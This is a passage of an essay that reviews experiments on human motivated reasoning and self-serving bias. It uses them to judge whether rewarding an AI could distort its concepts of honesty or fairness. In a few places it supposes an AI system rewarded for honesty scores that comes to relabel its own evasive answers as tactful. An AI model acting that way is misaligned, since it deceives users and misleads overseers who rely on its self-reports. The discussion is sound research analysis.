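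Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth values $20 for the charity as much as $10 for herself. The smallest sure amount she would accept in place of a 50% chance of $10 for herself is $4. In place of the charity's 50% chance of $20, she would accept no less than a sure $8 for the charity. She therefore values each gamble at 40% of its prize. Since $8 for the charity is worth $4 for herself, she should, if she is consistent, give up the charity's gamble for a sure $4 for herself, but not for less. If she accepts $3, she is treating the charity's risk as worse than she did when both options paid the charity.

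When Exley's participants didn't have to choose between money for themselves and money for a charity, they responded very similarly to their own risks and the charity's. When they did have to choose, they became more averse to the charity's risks and less averse to their own, and both changes led them to keep more money. Exley had already allowed for how much each person cared about the charity, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the changes.

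Exley's participants themselves showed that they could treat the two kinds of risk alike. This is better evidence of competence than the experiments on blame provide, because those experiments rely on onlookers.

However, there is no correct amount of dislike for a risk, so participants can only be judged on whether they are consistent. The experiment also doesn't show what they were thinking. They were told the chances, so lopsided evidence can't explain the result, but a participant might really have come to see the charity's gamble as a poor one, or might have known it was as good as ever and used the risk as an excuse. To find out whether stakes change what people believe, researchers have to ask about something people can get wrong.

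### Wishful thinking about electric shocks

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people misjudge what they see when the right answer is one they fear. They attached a stimulator to the wrists of 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory and adjusted the current until each person rated the pain at 7 to 9 out of 10. Participants then saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock a few seconds later, and in other rounds a right tilt did. The participant's answer did not affect the chance of a shock, but a correct answer could earn €1 or €20, depending on the round.

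Participants identified the tilt correctly 72.3% of the time when it meant safety and 68.6% of the time when it meant a possible shock. The tilt that signaled a shock kept switching between left and right, so a habit of answering "left" can't have produced the gap. Participants also reported their confidence, under a payment scheme that made honest reporting their best strategy, and these reports were also skewed toward safety.

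Engelmann and colleagues then ran three online experiments in which people risked losing money instead of getting a shock. Across all four experiments, with 1,114 participants, accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third. One of the online experiments included rounds in which nobody could lose anything. With a high bonus for accuracy, the same people scored 71.2% in those rounds but only 60.3% on patterns that threatened a loss.

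Their average score barely fell, because the accuracy they gained by leaning towards the comfortable answer when the pattern was safe offset most of what they lost when it wasn't. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the bias.

#### Paying more for accuracy

Higher pay did little to reduce the bias. In the experiment with the largest bias, the gap was 16.6 percentage points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. People offered the larger bonus took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were just as biased. This makes it unlikely that they were knowingly giving comfortable answers they didn't believe.

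Clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for patterns of easy and medium difficulty and about 8 points for the hardest. Wishful thinking was also greater in the other three experiments when the patterns were harder to read.

The fourth experiment shows how the two findings fit together. It gave people up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was enough time to count them. Those who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. Among people who sometimes counted, a higher bonus did reduce the bias. Money seems to help when it gets people to collect better evidence, but not when they can only think harder about what they have already glimpsed.

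Engelmann and colleagues hadn't expected this. They had started with a model in which people deceive themselves up to the point where the comfort stops being worth the cost. It predicts wishful thinking of

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where W is the difference between a person's belief in the right answer when it means safety and when it means danger. On the top line, σ is how much dread matters to the person, q is the chance that a dangerous pattern brings a shock, and Z is how bad the shock is. On the bottom, M is the prize for accuracy and λ is the mental effort of believing something against the evidence, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. The model got the effect of clarity right. But a larger M should have shrunk the bias directly, and it didn't, while raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious without making them significantly more biased. The revised model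 is simpler. People can deceive themselves at no cost up to a limit set by the evidence, and can't go beyond it. That is close to Kunda's view that people reach the conclusions they want only as far as reason permits.

The bias also disappeared when Engelmann and colleagues described the money as gains instead of losses. In a fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a particular kind of pattern appeared, while another 300 started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a particular kind appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The second group leaned about 5 points the other way, perhaps because some were hedging, to have a chance at the accuracy bonus if the gain didn't come.

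This complicates the comparison with AI, because reinforcement learning works through the size of the reward. A human bias that hardly responds to the size of the loss, and vanishes when the same money counts as a gain, looks more like an effect of fear than of payoffs. It still shows that a mind can misjudge threatening cases while judging others well, but it is weaker evidence that rewarding an AI would have the same effect.

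### When an unbiased person looks biased

Engelmann's participants judged each pattern afresh, but other researchers have studied whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery, told them how common each misfortune was, and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the news was good. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, quotes the group's conclusion that "we tend to discount bad news but embrace good news."

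Critics reply that unbiased people could produce this result. Bayes' rule is the standard rule for how far people should change a belief in response to new evidence, given what they already believed and how reliable the evidence is. Two people who follow it perfectly can react differently to the same news because they know different things.

For example, suppose that Tom and Aisha both think the average risk of burglary is 40%. Tom has an ordinary house, so he puts his own risk at 40%. Aisha has an alarm that halves the risk, so she puts hers at 20%. The experimenter then tells them that the average is really 30%. Tom lowers his estimate to 30% and Aisha lowers hers to 15%, and both are right to do so. But the experimenter, who doesn't know about the alarm, compares each first estimate with the true average. For Tom, 30% is lower than his estimate, which counts as good news, and he has moved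 10 points towards it. For Aisha, 30% is higher than her estimate, which counts as bad news, and she seems to have moved 5 points the wrong way. Together, their responses look like optimistic bias, though neither was influenced by what they wanted to be true.

In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton and colleagues tested whether the method itself creates the pattern. They ran three preregistered versions of the experiment, with 300 people in total, using events that were neither good nor bad. The usual analyses still seemed to show lopsided updating, even though participants had no reason to prefer either answer. Neil Garrett and Sharot have argued that the optimism still appears with better methods, and they may be partly right. But a method that finds optimism about neutral events can't do much to show that wishes distort beliefs, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments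 that control what people know.

### Good news and bad news about oneself

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective feedback about their intelligence and looks. People who got good news revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Those who got bad news paid less attention to how strong the evidence was, revised their beliefs less predictably, and were reluctant to learn more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference.

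*Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011; published in a journal in 2022) reports a similar result. The experimenters gave 656 students an IQ test and asked each how likely they were to be in the top half. The students then received hints that they knew to be right three times out of four, and restated their beliefs after each one. Because the experimenters knew each student's earlier belief and the reliability of the hints, they could calculate the Bayesian answer. Students generally changed their beliefs too little, and changed them less after hints that they were in the bottom half than after hints that they were in the top half. Both errors were much smaller when some of the students did the same task on behalf of a robot. Many students, especially the less confident ones, preferred not to receive information about their ability.

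The experimenters asked for beliefs directly and knew how informative the feedback was, so they avoided Tom and Aisha's problem. But they couldn't assign intelligence at random. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, points out that when the news is about a personal trait, the people who get good news differ from those who get bad news, and the same trait may affect how well they reason. Clever people get more good news about their intelligence and may also be better at Bayes' rule, which would make good news look easier to learn from. This is a reasonable worry about intelligence tests, but it fits Eil and Rao's results less well, since, as Barron notes, they found the asymmetry for looks and not for IQ.

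### The case against

Coutts asked whether a comparison with one neutral task is enough. In this experiment, 326 people in New York judged how likely it was that each of four events had happened. The events were scoring in the top 15% on a short maths and English quiz, guessing the temperature on a past day to within five degrees, and two outcomes of virtual dice rolls. For each event, participants drew a token from a bag to determine whether they could win $80 if it had happened. They then received three hints, each from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group of three. Two of the gremlins always told the truth and one always lied.

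Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely should move to 67% after a "yes" from a signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and to 33% after a "no". Based on the weights Coutts estimated, people with something at stake would move to about 60% and 37%. They responded more to bad news than to good, which is the opposite of wishful thinking, but people with nothing at stake would move by almost the same amount, to about 60% and 36%.

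In Coutts's experiment, a random 30% of participants judged somebody else's quiz score instead of their own. People updated more lopsidedly about their own scores than about somebody else's. That comparison alone would have suggested that pride was responsible, but people also updated lopsidedly about the dice, where pride was not at stake. This is a problem for studies that compare news about oneself with a single neutral task, including those of Eil and Rao and of Mobius and colleagues.

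The events in Coutts's experiment were rare, though, so 63% of the hints were negative, and people who got longer runs of negative hints gave them more weight. The tendency to give bad news more weight may therefore come partly from the mix of hints, but that mix doesn't explain why having a stake in the outcome made so little difference.

Barron's experiment had no such imbalance. In London and Berlin, 222 people tried to work out which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. One held five blue balls and three red, the other three blue and five red. Barron told them the starting probability, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and then showed them five balls drawn one at a time. For some people, one urn was worth £10 and the other 10p, while for the rest both were worth 10p. Some of those hoping for £10 understated their chances so that they'd still earn something for accuracy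 if they lost. Barron measured this hedging separately and corrected for it.

On average, people updated much as Bayes' rule requires, whether or not they had a financial stake in the answer. Barron also compared the beliefs of people who had the same information. None of the 45 comparisons showed a significant difference between good news and bad news, or between people with and without a stake. This design fully answers the Bayesian objection, because the experimenter supplied all the relevant information participants had.

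### Where the dispute stands

By Barron's count, three economics papers had found that people learn more from good news, three had found that they learn more from bad news, and five, including Barron's own, had found no difference. Most psychologists, by contrast, had reported more learning from good news. According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that wishes affect what people predict will happen but not the probabilities they state, a distinction that may matter here.

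Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested more than 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where nearly everyone prefers one answer but few have pride or politics at stake. People's trust in news didn't depend on whether it was good, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even a modest effect. But Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, used a new design with its own control condition and found a strong asymmetry between responses to good and bad news, apparently because of how the news made people feel.

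My reading of the pattern would be too neat if it rested on ambiguity alone.

Barron's participants knew the exact contents of the urns, while Engelmann's only glimpsed each pattern, which probably explains some of the difference between their results. But the people in Engelmann's fifth experiment who stood to gain money saw similarly brief flashes and showed no wishful thinking. Unclear evidence seems to make wishful thinking easier, but the prospect of a few extra pounds may not be enough to produce it. Fear has produced it more consistently in these experiments, and the evidence on pride is mixed.

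The Bayesian objection doesn't apply to the two experiments with the clearest biases. Exley's participants knew the chances, so different prior beliefs can't explain why they valued the same risk differently. Engelmann and colleagues varied which tilt was dangerous. This separated the threat from what people knew, much as assigning roles at random did in the injury-claim experiments.

Engelmann and colleagues could also test the objection directly. A person who follows Bayes' rule may be wrong about any one pattern, but over many rounds their average belief that they have seen a dangerous pattern should match how often they expect one to appear. Half of the patterns in the shock experiment were dangerous. Participants' average belief was 48.57%, a small but statistically significant shortfall. Someone who wrongly assumed from the start that dangerous patterns were less common could produce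 this shortfall without any wishful thinking, but people who knew the true rate and followed Bayes' rule could not.

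## Does the concept change, or only its use in one's own case?

A stake in the answer can shift people's verdicts, but the shift alone doesn't show which part of the judgment went wrong. Ruth, for example, might claim two-thirds of the credit for a joint project because the idea was hers. One test is to ask her the next morning about a quarrel over credit between two colleagues, and see whether she now favours whoever had the idea there too. Few experiments include this second step, so researchers usually have to rely on less direct evidence to work out where a bias arises.

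### Definitions that suit the person using them

In a 1977 survey, 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. Nearly all of them could be above average by their own definition of a good professor if each goes by the quality they have worked on most, such as inspiring lectures, careful research or patient supervision. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) makes this point and adds that people may come by such definitions innocently. Someone who learned to drive in Boston needed different skills from someone who learned on country roads, and each may sincerely believe that the skills they needed are what make a good driver.

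People's self-ratings seem to be more biased when a trait is loosely defined. In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people rate themselves too highly on traits that could describe many kinds of behaviour, but found no discernible bias on traits like punctuality, where everyone agrees what counts. McElwee and Dunning (1995), in *Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, found that people who called themselves dominant associated dominance with its more attractive forms. When the experimenters led participants to describe themselves differently, the participants did so by revising what the trait meant.

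But a fixed definition doesn't always remove the bias. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of chess players, whose official ratings are an objective measure of their ability. The players knew their ratings and what the ratings meant, and still overrated themselves. So redefining the trait must be only one of the ways people think well of themselves.

Dunning and colleagues tested whether a wish can change a definition by inducing the wish in only half of their participants. They told 32 Cornell University students to expect a role play about therapy. Half expected to play the therapist in front of the others, and half expected only to watch. While they waited, they all read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, the youngest in her family and good at verbal tests, among other things. They rated how much each attribute had helped her succeed, and then said which ones they had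 themselves. The students who expected to play the therapist rated the attributes they shared with Beth as more important than the ones they lacked, by about half a standard deviation. The observers showed no such preference.

In another experiment, 24 students took a word test that the experimenters had made either easy or very hard. They told students with the easy version that they were in the top 15% nationally, and students with the hard one that they were in the bottom 30%. The students then filled in a questionnaire, supposedly as a favour to somebody else, about why a stranger's marriage had lasted 25 years. Those who had failed the test gave more weight to attributes they had themselves, such as being the youngest child or having had a serious relationship before college. Those who had succeeded showed little of this tendency. A bad score on a word test isn't evidence about what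 makes a marriage last, so the wish to feel better is a more plausible cause than anything the students learned from the test.

### Judging strangers by the new definition

These students rated only attributes. Dunning and colleagues' last experiment tested whether people also judge others differently, which makes it closer to the case of Ruth and her colleagues' quarrel. A week or two beforehand, 20 students had picked the traits that described them best and worst. After passing or failing the same word test, they rated four imaginary people on leadership, creativity, likely success in marriage, ability as a student, and likability. One of the four had the student's own traits, and another had traits that the student had said described them worst. The other two were based on a different student's answers, to check that ratings of the first pair didn't differ merely because people claim attractive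 traits for themselves.

Students who had failed rated the person like themselves 5.2 out of 7 on average and the person unlike themselves 4.1. Students who had succeeded rated the two about equally, at 4.5 and 4.6. Failing did not change how students compared the two people built from someone else's traits.

So the distortion spread to judgments of strangers, as the entanglement reply predicts. However, praising somebody just like you is also a way of praising yourself, so these judgments weren't fully disinterested. The students might also have just warmed to people like themselves, since they found them more likable as well. After failing, students rated the similar person 1.4 points higher on leadership but only 0.3 points higher on ability as a student, which is easier to define. This suggests that definitions mattered, but only 11 students failed the test, so the difference could easily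 be chance.

The whole set of experiments calls for similar caution. Dunning and colleagues checked their results after what they had expected to be a first wave of participants, found that the effects were already statistically significant, and stopped collecting data. They took this as a sign of how strong the effects were. But checking results along the way and stopping once they are significant raises the rate of false positives above the usual 5%. In all three experiments, the key comparison was only just significant at the 5% level.

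If the effects are real, they seem to be brief. Dunning and colleagues, following Kunda, think that people make up these flattering theories when a question touches their self-esteem, rather than holding them all the time. If so, the students may have gone back to their ordinary idea of a good leader when they felt better. That would make the human precedent less alarming as evidence about AI, because the effect in people would be temporary, whereas training changes an AI system's parameters and the change remains after the reward stops.

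Their results also suggest a weakness in the entanglement reply. A student who decides that youngest children make better spouses will misjudge other people's marriages, but nobody is likely to catch the mistake. Wide use protects a concept only where people get accuracy feedback, meaning evidence or consequences that correct a wrong judgment.

### Criteria for a job and for a good study

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported what looked like a very clear case of people changing a standard. Evaluators considering applicants for police chief saw the same qualities in a man as in an identically described woman, but changed their minds about which qualities the job needs, such as toughness or communication skills, in whichever way favoured the man. Evaluators who did this also thought of themselves as more objective. Lopsided evidence can't explain this result, because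 the evaluators changed only the criteria.

The finding did not replicate. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), a team that included Uhlmann, repeated the experiment with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science*. Men slightly favoured the female applicant, women had no consistent preference, and the applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria. The team also asked 194 scientists to forecast the results, and 184 expected men to favour the male applicant.

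Attitudes may have changed since 2005, and Tierney and colleagues suspect that men who are used to such studies now overcorrect to avoid looking sexist. They also found that evaluators who considered themselves highly objective set criteria that favoured women. So people might still adjust their criteria to suit the applicant they prefer, with the preference now reversed. But that is a generous reading of a replication that found the opposite effect, and the original result shouldn't count for much here. Even if it were reliable, it couldn't show whether someone who had demanded toughness in order to favour a man would go on demanding it from everyone else, because it came from comparing evaluators who were considering different applicants.

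People also have standards for what counts as good evidence. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied people who believed that young children do better at home than in day care but who planned to use day care when they became parents, so their hopes conflicted with their beliefs. They read about two studies, one that randomly assigned children to home or day care and one that statistically matched similar children. They favoured whichever method had produced the result they hoped for.

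Charles Ebersole, one of Tierney's co-authors, ran a larger version in 2019 that included people who already had children. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the effect had reversed. People favoured the method that supported what they already believed, even when they wished that belief were wrong. Being a parent with a child in day care made no difference. When people had to say which method was better before seeing the results, their beliefs no longer affected their choice.

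Ebersole's participants changed their standards to fit the answer, but their expectations seem to have mattered more than their wishes. This is a problem for the argument from human bias, which depends on wishes causing the change. Changing standards to fit expectations may not even be a mistake, because a study that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be flawed than one that agrees with it.

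### When the adviser learns about the bonus

Suppose a financial adviser earns a bonus for recommending one of two investments, and recommends it. The adviser may know that the other is better for the client, or may have come to believe that the one with the bonus is better. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in 2020 by varying when advisers heard about the bonus.

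The Evidence-Based Investor explains that the experimenters asked advisers to judge which of the two investments suited the client better, recommend one, and say which they would choose for themselves. Some advisers knew before judging the investments that recommending investment A would earn them a bonus. Others found out only after privately deciding which was more suitable, but before making their recommendation.

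Both groups could earn the same bonus by recommending A, but advisers who learned about the bonus early were more likely to give biased advice, and their own beliefs and preferences about the investments also shifted. If the advisers had only been willing to give bad advice for money, the timing shouldn't have mattered. An adviser only pretending to like A would have had little reason to want it personally, except perhaps to look consistent. As with the players in the injury case who learned their role late, people who first judge the options without a stake seem harder to bias later.

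Gneezy and colleagues also found that the bias survived when advisers had very little justification for it, but disappeared when they had none. People who were happy to lie for the money could have kept recommending A anyway. Most of the advisers in the study seem to have needed to be able to tell themselves that A was a reasonable choice, and seem to have still understood what a reasonable choice was. Their idea of good advice limited what they would recommend, even while they were looking for an excuse not to follow it.

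It is harder to say what changed in the advisers' thinking. If the investments differed in risk and likely return, as investments usually do, an adviser could favour A by overlooking its drawbacks or by deciding that safety mattered more than profit for this client. The first would be a biased use of evidence, and the second a change in the standard. The timing effect shows that advisers often weren't just misreporting what they believed, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

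### Treating two cases as different kinds of case

Double standards can be interpreted more charitably. Rai and Holyoak (2011), in *The Rational Hypocrite*, point out that calling someone a hypocrite means claiming that the person treats two similar cases differently. The accused may honestly think that the cases aren't alike. For example, a critic might say that nobody can consistently defend a woman's right to an abortion and want to ban drinking during pregnancy, since both concern her control over her own body. But someone who holds both views can reply that going through with an unwanted pregnancy is a far greater burden on a woman than giving up alcohol for the same length of time.

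Rai and Holyoak tested whether accusations of hypocrisy follow this logic. They asked 59 people about stories such as one in which a judge considers reducing an embezzler's mandatory five-year sentence to two. In one version, the other convicts serving longer sentences were thieves and money launderers, and in the second they had committed violent crimes like homicide. Across the stories, people rated the unequal treatment 4.54 out of 7 for hypocrisy when the cases were similar and 3.27 when they weren't.

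A second experiment kept the cases the same and changed what the decision-maker stood to gain. In one case, a governor who had campaigned for minimum sentences considered shortening the sentence of a drunk driver who had killed someone. People rated the hypocrisy of this at 5.64 when the driver's rich family was likely to become a big donor, and at 3.58 when the family was poor.

Bayes' rule can explain why the money should matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer initially thinks the governor is equally likely to be a hypocrite or to sincerely see a real difference between the cases. A sincere governor would shorten the sentence 40% of the time, whether the family was rich or poor. A hypocrite would shorten it 80% of the time for a rich family and 20% for a poor one. If the governor shortens the sentence of a rich family's son, the chance of hypocrisy rises to 0.8 / (0.8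 + 0.4), or about 67%. If the family is poor, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%.

This is a good account of how onlookers decide whether someone is a hypocrite, but Rai and Holyoak didn't test anyone with a stake. Their objection matters most for experiments in which people chose their own position. Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants, for example, may have honestly thought that their reasons for taking the easier job made a difference, though the digit-memory result counts a little against this. The objection is much weaker where experimenters assigned the stakes. A coin toss that makes someone the plaintiff gives that person no new reason to think the plaintiff deserves more. Exley's participants judged the charity's risks with and without their own money at stake, and the odds were the same in both cases.

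Rai and Holyoak also raise, as a question for future research, the less innocent possibility that people with something to gain may change their minds about how similar the cases are. Ruth might agree that ideas and work count equally in joint projects, but decide that hers wasn't a joint project because her colleague was "helping out". She only has to put this one case in a different category. She can keep the same standard and the same memory of the facts, and go on judging every other quarrel as before.

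This would seriously weaken the entanglement reply. A system rewarded for a high honesty score could come to classify its own evasive answers as tactful, while still recognising evasion by a character in a novel.

But it may be hard to change how a concept applies to one case without affecting others. Rai and Holyoak built their account on earlier work about slippery-slope arguments by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. On that view, accepting one thing into a category widens the category, which makes similar things more likely to be accepted too. If Ruth keeps excusing herself because her colleagues were only helping, she may start to accept that excuse from other people. How far a distortion spreads would then depend on how different the rewarded cases seem from the rest. People can very clearly distinguish their own case from someone else's, but it is less obvious that an AI system would represent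 its rewarded answers as a separate kind.

### Moral values and factual beliefs

The section so far has considered whether a wish can distort an evaluative concept while beliefs about the facts stay the same. Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, studied whether values can distort beliefs about the facts. Values can reasonably depend on facts. Someone who learns that animals feel pain much as humans do may decide that eating them is wrong. But wanting everyone to be vegetarian isn't evidence about how much pain animals feel.

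In January 2020, Barron, Becker and Huck asked a representative sample of 1,500 Americans about six subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Each subject had a factual statement and a moral one. For animal welfare, people said how likely it was that "Animals feel less pain than humans", and how much they agreed that "It is wrong to eat animals". One group gave its factual beliefs without first hearing the moral statements. Another answered the moral questions first, which brought their values to mind before they considered the facts.

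Overall, the two groups had almost identical beliefs. But when the researchers separated people by their politics, as they had planned in advance, they found that the moral questions had pushed the left and the right in opposite directions. Each side had moved towards the average belief of its own party's supporters, and the movements had cancelled out. The shift was nearly as large as the gap between left and right among people who hadn't seen the moral questions first.

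Money had no such effect. In another version, people decided whether to donate to related charities on the same screen where they gave their beliefs and values. They could have justified keeping their money by deciding that the cause was less important, but they didn't. People also didn't slant their answers when they knew that somebody else would see those answers before deciding whether to donate. Barron and colleagues conclude that deep values move beliefs more strongly than financial incentives do. That may be right, but the financial incentive was weak, since anybody who wanted to keep the money could decline to donate.

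The result is a problem for the view that the world model is the stable part of a mind and that values rest on top of it. If moral questions can change what people believe about animal pain, then their world model can change too, at least on matters close to what they care about. It is less clear that the participants' beliefs really changed. Being asked about abortion or migration might have prompted them to answer as loyal Republicans or Democrats, and statements like "All countries benefit from the free movement of labor" are hard enough to check that they could do so without feeling dishonest. The shift towards the party average fits that explanation about as well as it fits a change in belief.

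### Which findings threaten the entanglement reply

The table sorts the main human findings by where the error most likely arose. Some could belong in more than one place.

| Finding | Where the error probably lies | What it means for the entanglement reply |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the injury case predict a self-serving award until they list their weaknesses | Lopsided evidence | Concept untouched |
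| People read a threatening pattern as a safe one | Reading of unclear evidence | Concept untouched |
| Gneezy and colleagues: advisers favour the investment that pays them | Evidence or standard, with some misreporting possible | Concept still limits the bias |
| Dunning and colleagues: students who fail a test prize their own traits | Standard moves, and affects judgments of strangers | Damage spreads, as the reply predicts, but nothing corrects it |
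| Barron and colleagues: moral questions push factual beliefs towards the party line | World model, or misreporting | Casts doubt on a steady world model |
| Law students predict the judge even-handedly but call a self-serving sum fair | Misapplication, unless they were bargaining | Threatens it |
| Exley's participants discount a charity's risks when their own money is at stake | Misapplication, unless they knew it was an excuse | Threatens it |

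The last two findings are the real counterexamples. In both, people gave a self-serving verdict on a case, or a kind of risk, that they were able to judge even-handedly. If those verdicts were sincere, they are local distortions, which shouldn't happen if the entanglement reply is right.

In most of the other findings, the shared concept stays the same. These findings are a reason to control what evidence a system looks at, but they don't show that reward would corrupt its concept of honesty or fairness.

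But sincerity is hardest to check in the two real counterexamples, because researchers cannot pay a law student for the correct opinion about a fair settlement, or one of Exley's participants for the correct dislike of risk. Where researchers can pay for accuracy, the errors that remain mostly come from how people handle the evidence. Human experiments are therefore good evidence that stakes can distort what people believe, but weaker evidence that stakes distort the evaluative concept itself.

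## Professionals with a stake in their own judgments

Most of the people in these experiments were students or volunteers judging an unfamiliar case for small sums. A defender of the entanglement reply could say that they went wrong because they had little experience and little at stake. Someone who uses a concept every working day, and suffers when they get it wrong, might have a version of it that is harder to distort than that of a student who has played a plaintiff for half an hour. A language model has also had a great deal of practice with concepts like honesty, so professionals may be the better comparison.

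### Which school districts are comparable

When teachers' unions and school boards negotiate pay, they look at what similar districts pay, but they can disagree about which districts are similar. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, predicted that each side would choose the comparisons that suited it. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote to all the school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions in Pennsylvania, asking them to list nearby places comparable to their own.

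Teachers earned more in the places that union heads listed than in the places that board presidents listed. Strikes were more common where the pay gap between the two lists was larger.

This can happen without either side getting a fact wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district's six neighbours pay their teachers $36,000, $38,000, $40,000, $42,000, $44,000 and $46,000. The union lists the four that pay most, which average $43,000, and the board lists the four that pay least, which average $39,000. Each can defend its choices, since one neighbour has a similar number of pupils and another has similar house prices. The averages differ by $4,000 even though both sides agree about what every district pays. This is close to Rai and Holyoak's suggestion that people with something to gain may change their minds about which cases are alike.

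These were experienced people with real salaries at stake, and contract talks recur. If practice alone cured the bias, it should have been smaller here. But in other ways the survey is weaker evidence of bias than the laboratory studies. Autor notes that it wasn't an experiment, that the lists may have been strategic, and that some third factor may have been involved. A union head who privately thinks the board's list is reasonable might still submit one that helps the union's case, even to a researcher. Existing hostility between the two sides could also lead both to choose extreme comparisons and make a strike more likely, without either effect causing the other.

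Selection is a further problem, because people who already believe that teachers are underpaid are probably more likely to lead the union.

### Managers who bought houses in a bubble

The main doubt about the union heads is whether they believed their own lists. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked what another group of professionals believed by looking at what they did with their own money.

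The professionals worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans and selling claims on the repayments. House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%, and securitised mortgages were at the centre of the financial crisis that followed. Many people suspected that the bankers had expected the crash and sold the securities anyway. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that bankers who expected a crash would have sold their own homes before it, or at least not bought more.

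Cheng and colleagues took 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They used public records to trace every home each manager had owned between 2000 and 2010. They did the same for 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar financial firms but didn't cover housebuilders, and for 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't practise property law. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners during the boom.

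| | Managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra home or a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

In 2005 the managers bought extra or more expensive homes considerably more often than the analysts did, so they weren't getting out of the housing market. The difference remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already had more than one home. The difference between the managers and the lawyers could have been chance.

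Cheng and colleagues also compared what each person earned from trading homes with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they had in 2000. Trading lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and the other two groups' returns by about 2 points each. After adjusting for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts.

Managers who expected a crash might still have bought houses during the boom because their bonuses were large. Their average income when they bought was about $246,000 before the boom and $339,000 during it. But a manager who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, and should have bought something cheaper relative to income. Instead, the average price the managers paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. The analysts' average rose by the same amount, from 2.9 to 3.1. The managers might also have bet against housing in some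 way that doesn't appear in property records, though such bets were difficult to make at the time.

The managers probably believed that house prices were safe, since few people would buy a second home to keep up a pretence. Their purchases are better evidence of sincerity than any of the laboratory studies provide, because a student might give up a $1 bonus, or even €100, for the satisfaction of standing by a client.

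It is much less clear whether they believed it *because* they had a stake. They knew different things from the analysts and lawyers, so their beliefs could differ without wishful thinking, as Tom's and Aisha's did about burglary. People who are optimistic about housing may also choose to work in mortgages. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble, and their tests don't distinguish between reasons for missing it.

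One comparison within the industry comes closer to isolating the effect of having a stake. Of the 400 managers, 161 worked for firms that issued the securities and 239 for firms that invested in them. Both groups had reason to hope the market would hold up, but the issuers made their living from selling the product, while the investors had more reason to look for faults in it. The issuers did 6 points worse than the investors when trading their own homes. This result counts against the popular story that the sellers knew they were selling rubbish. It could arise because selling something makes people believe in it, or because believers go into sales.

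However, some of the managers' extra enthusiasm at the height of the boom may have come from where they worked. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at managers and analysts at the same 19 firms, the gap in purchases for 2004 and 2005 fell to 2.5 per 100 homeowners a year, which could easily be due to chance. It was about 9 in the two years before and in the two years after. The samples are too small to show how much of the enthusiasm came from the workplace.

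If the job did cause the optimism, the optimism spread from the securities, where the managers had a financial incentive for it, to their own home purchases, on which they lost money. The entanglement reply predicts that sort of spread and relies on the resulting losses to correct the distortion. Here, rising prices made each purchase look wise until 2006, and the losses came only afterward.

### Experts hired by one side

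The forensic experts are the most useful of the three groups because researchers assigned their stakes at random. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess, among other things, how likely an offender is to reoffend. They often use a risk-assessment instrument, a list of items about the offender that they score by set rules. Prosecutors usually want a high score and defence lawyers a low one.

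Lawyers look for experts who they think will support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, so opposing experts in real trials may have disagreed before anybody hired them. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that being hired changes anyone's mind. To rule out the effect of lawyers' choices, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 practising experts. They paid the experts to review offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and the rest for the defence. According to Big Think, everyone scored the same four files, which came from real past cases.

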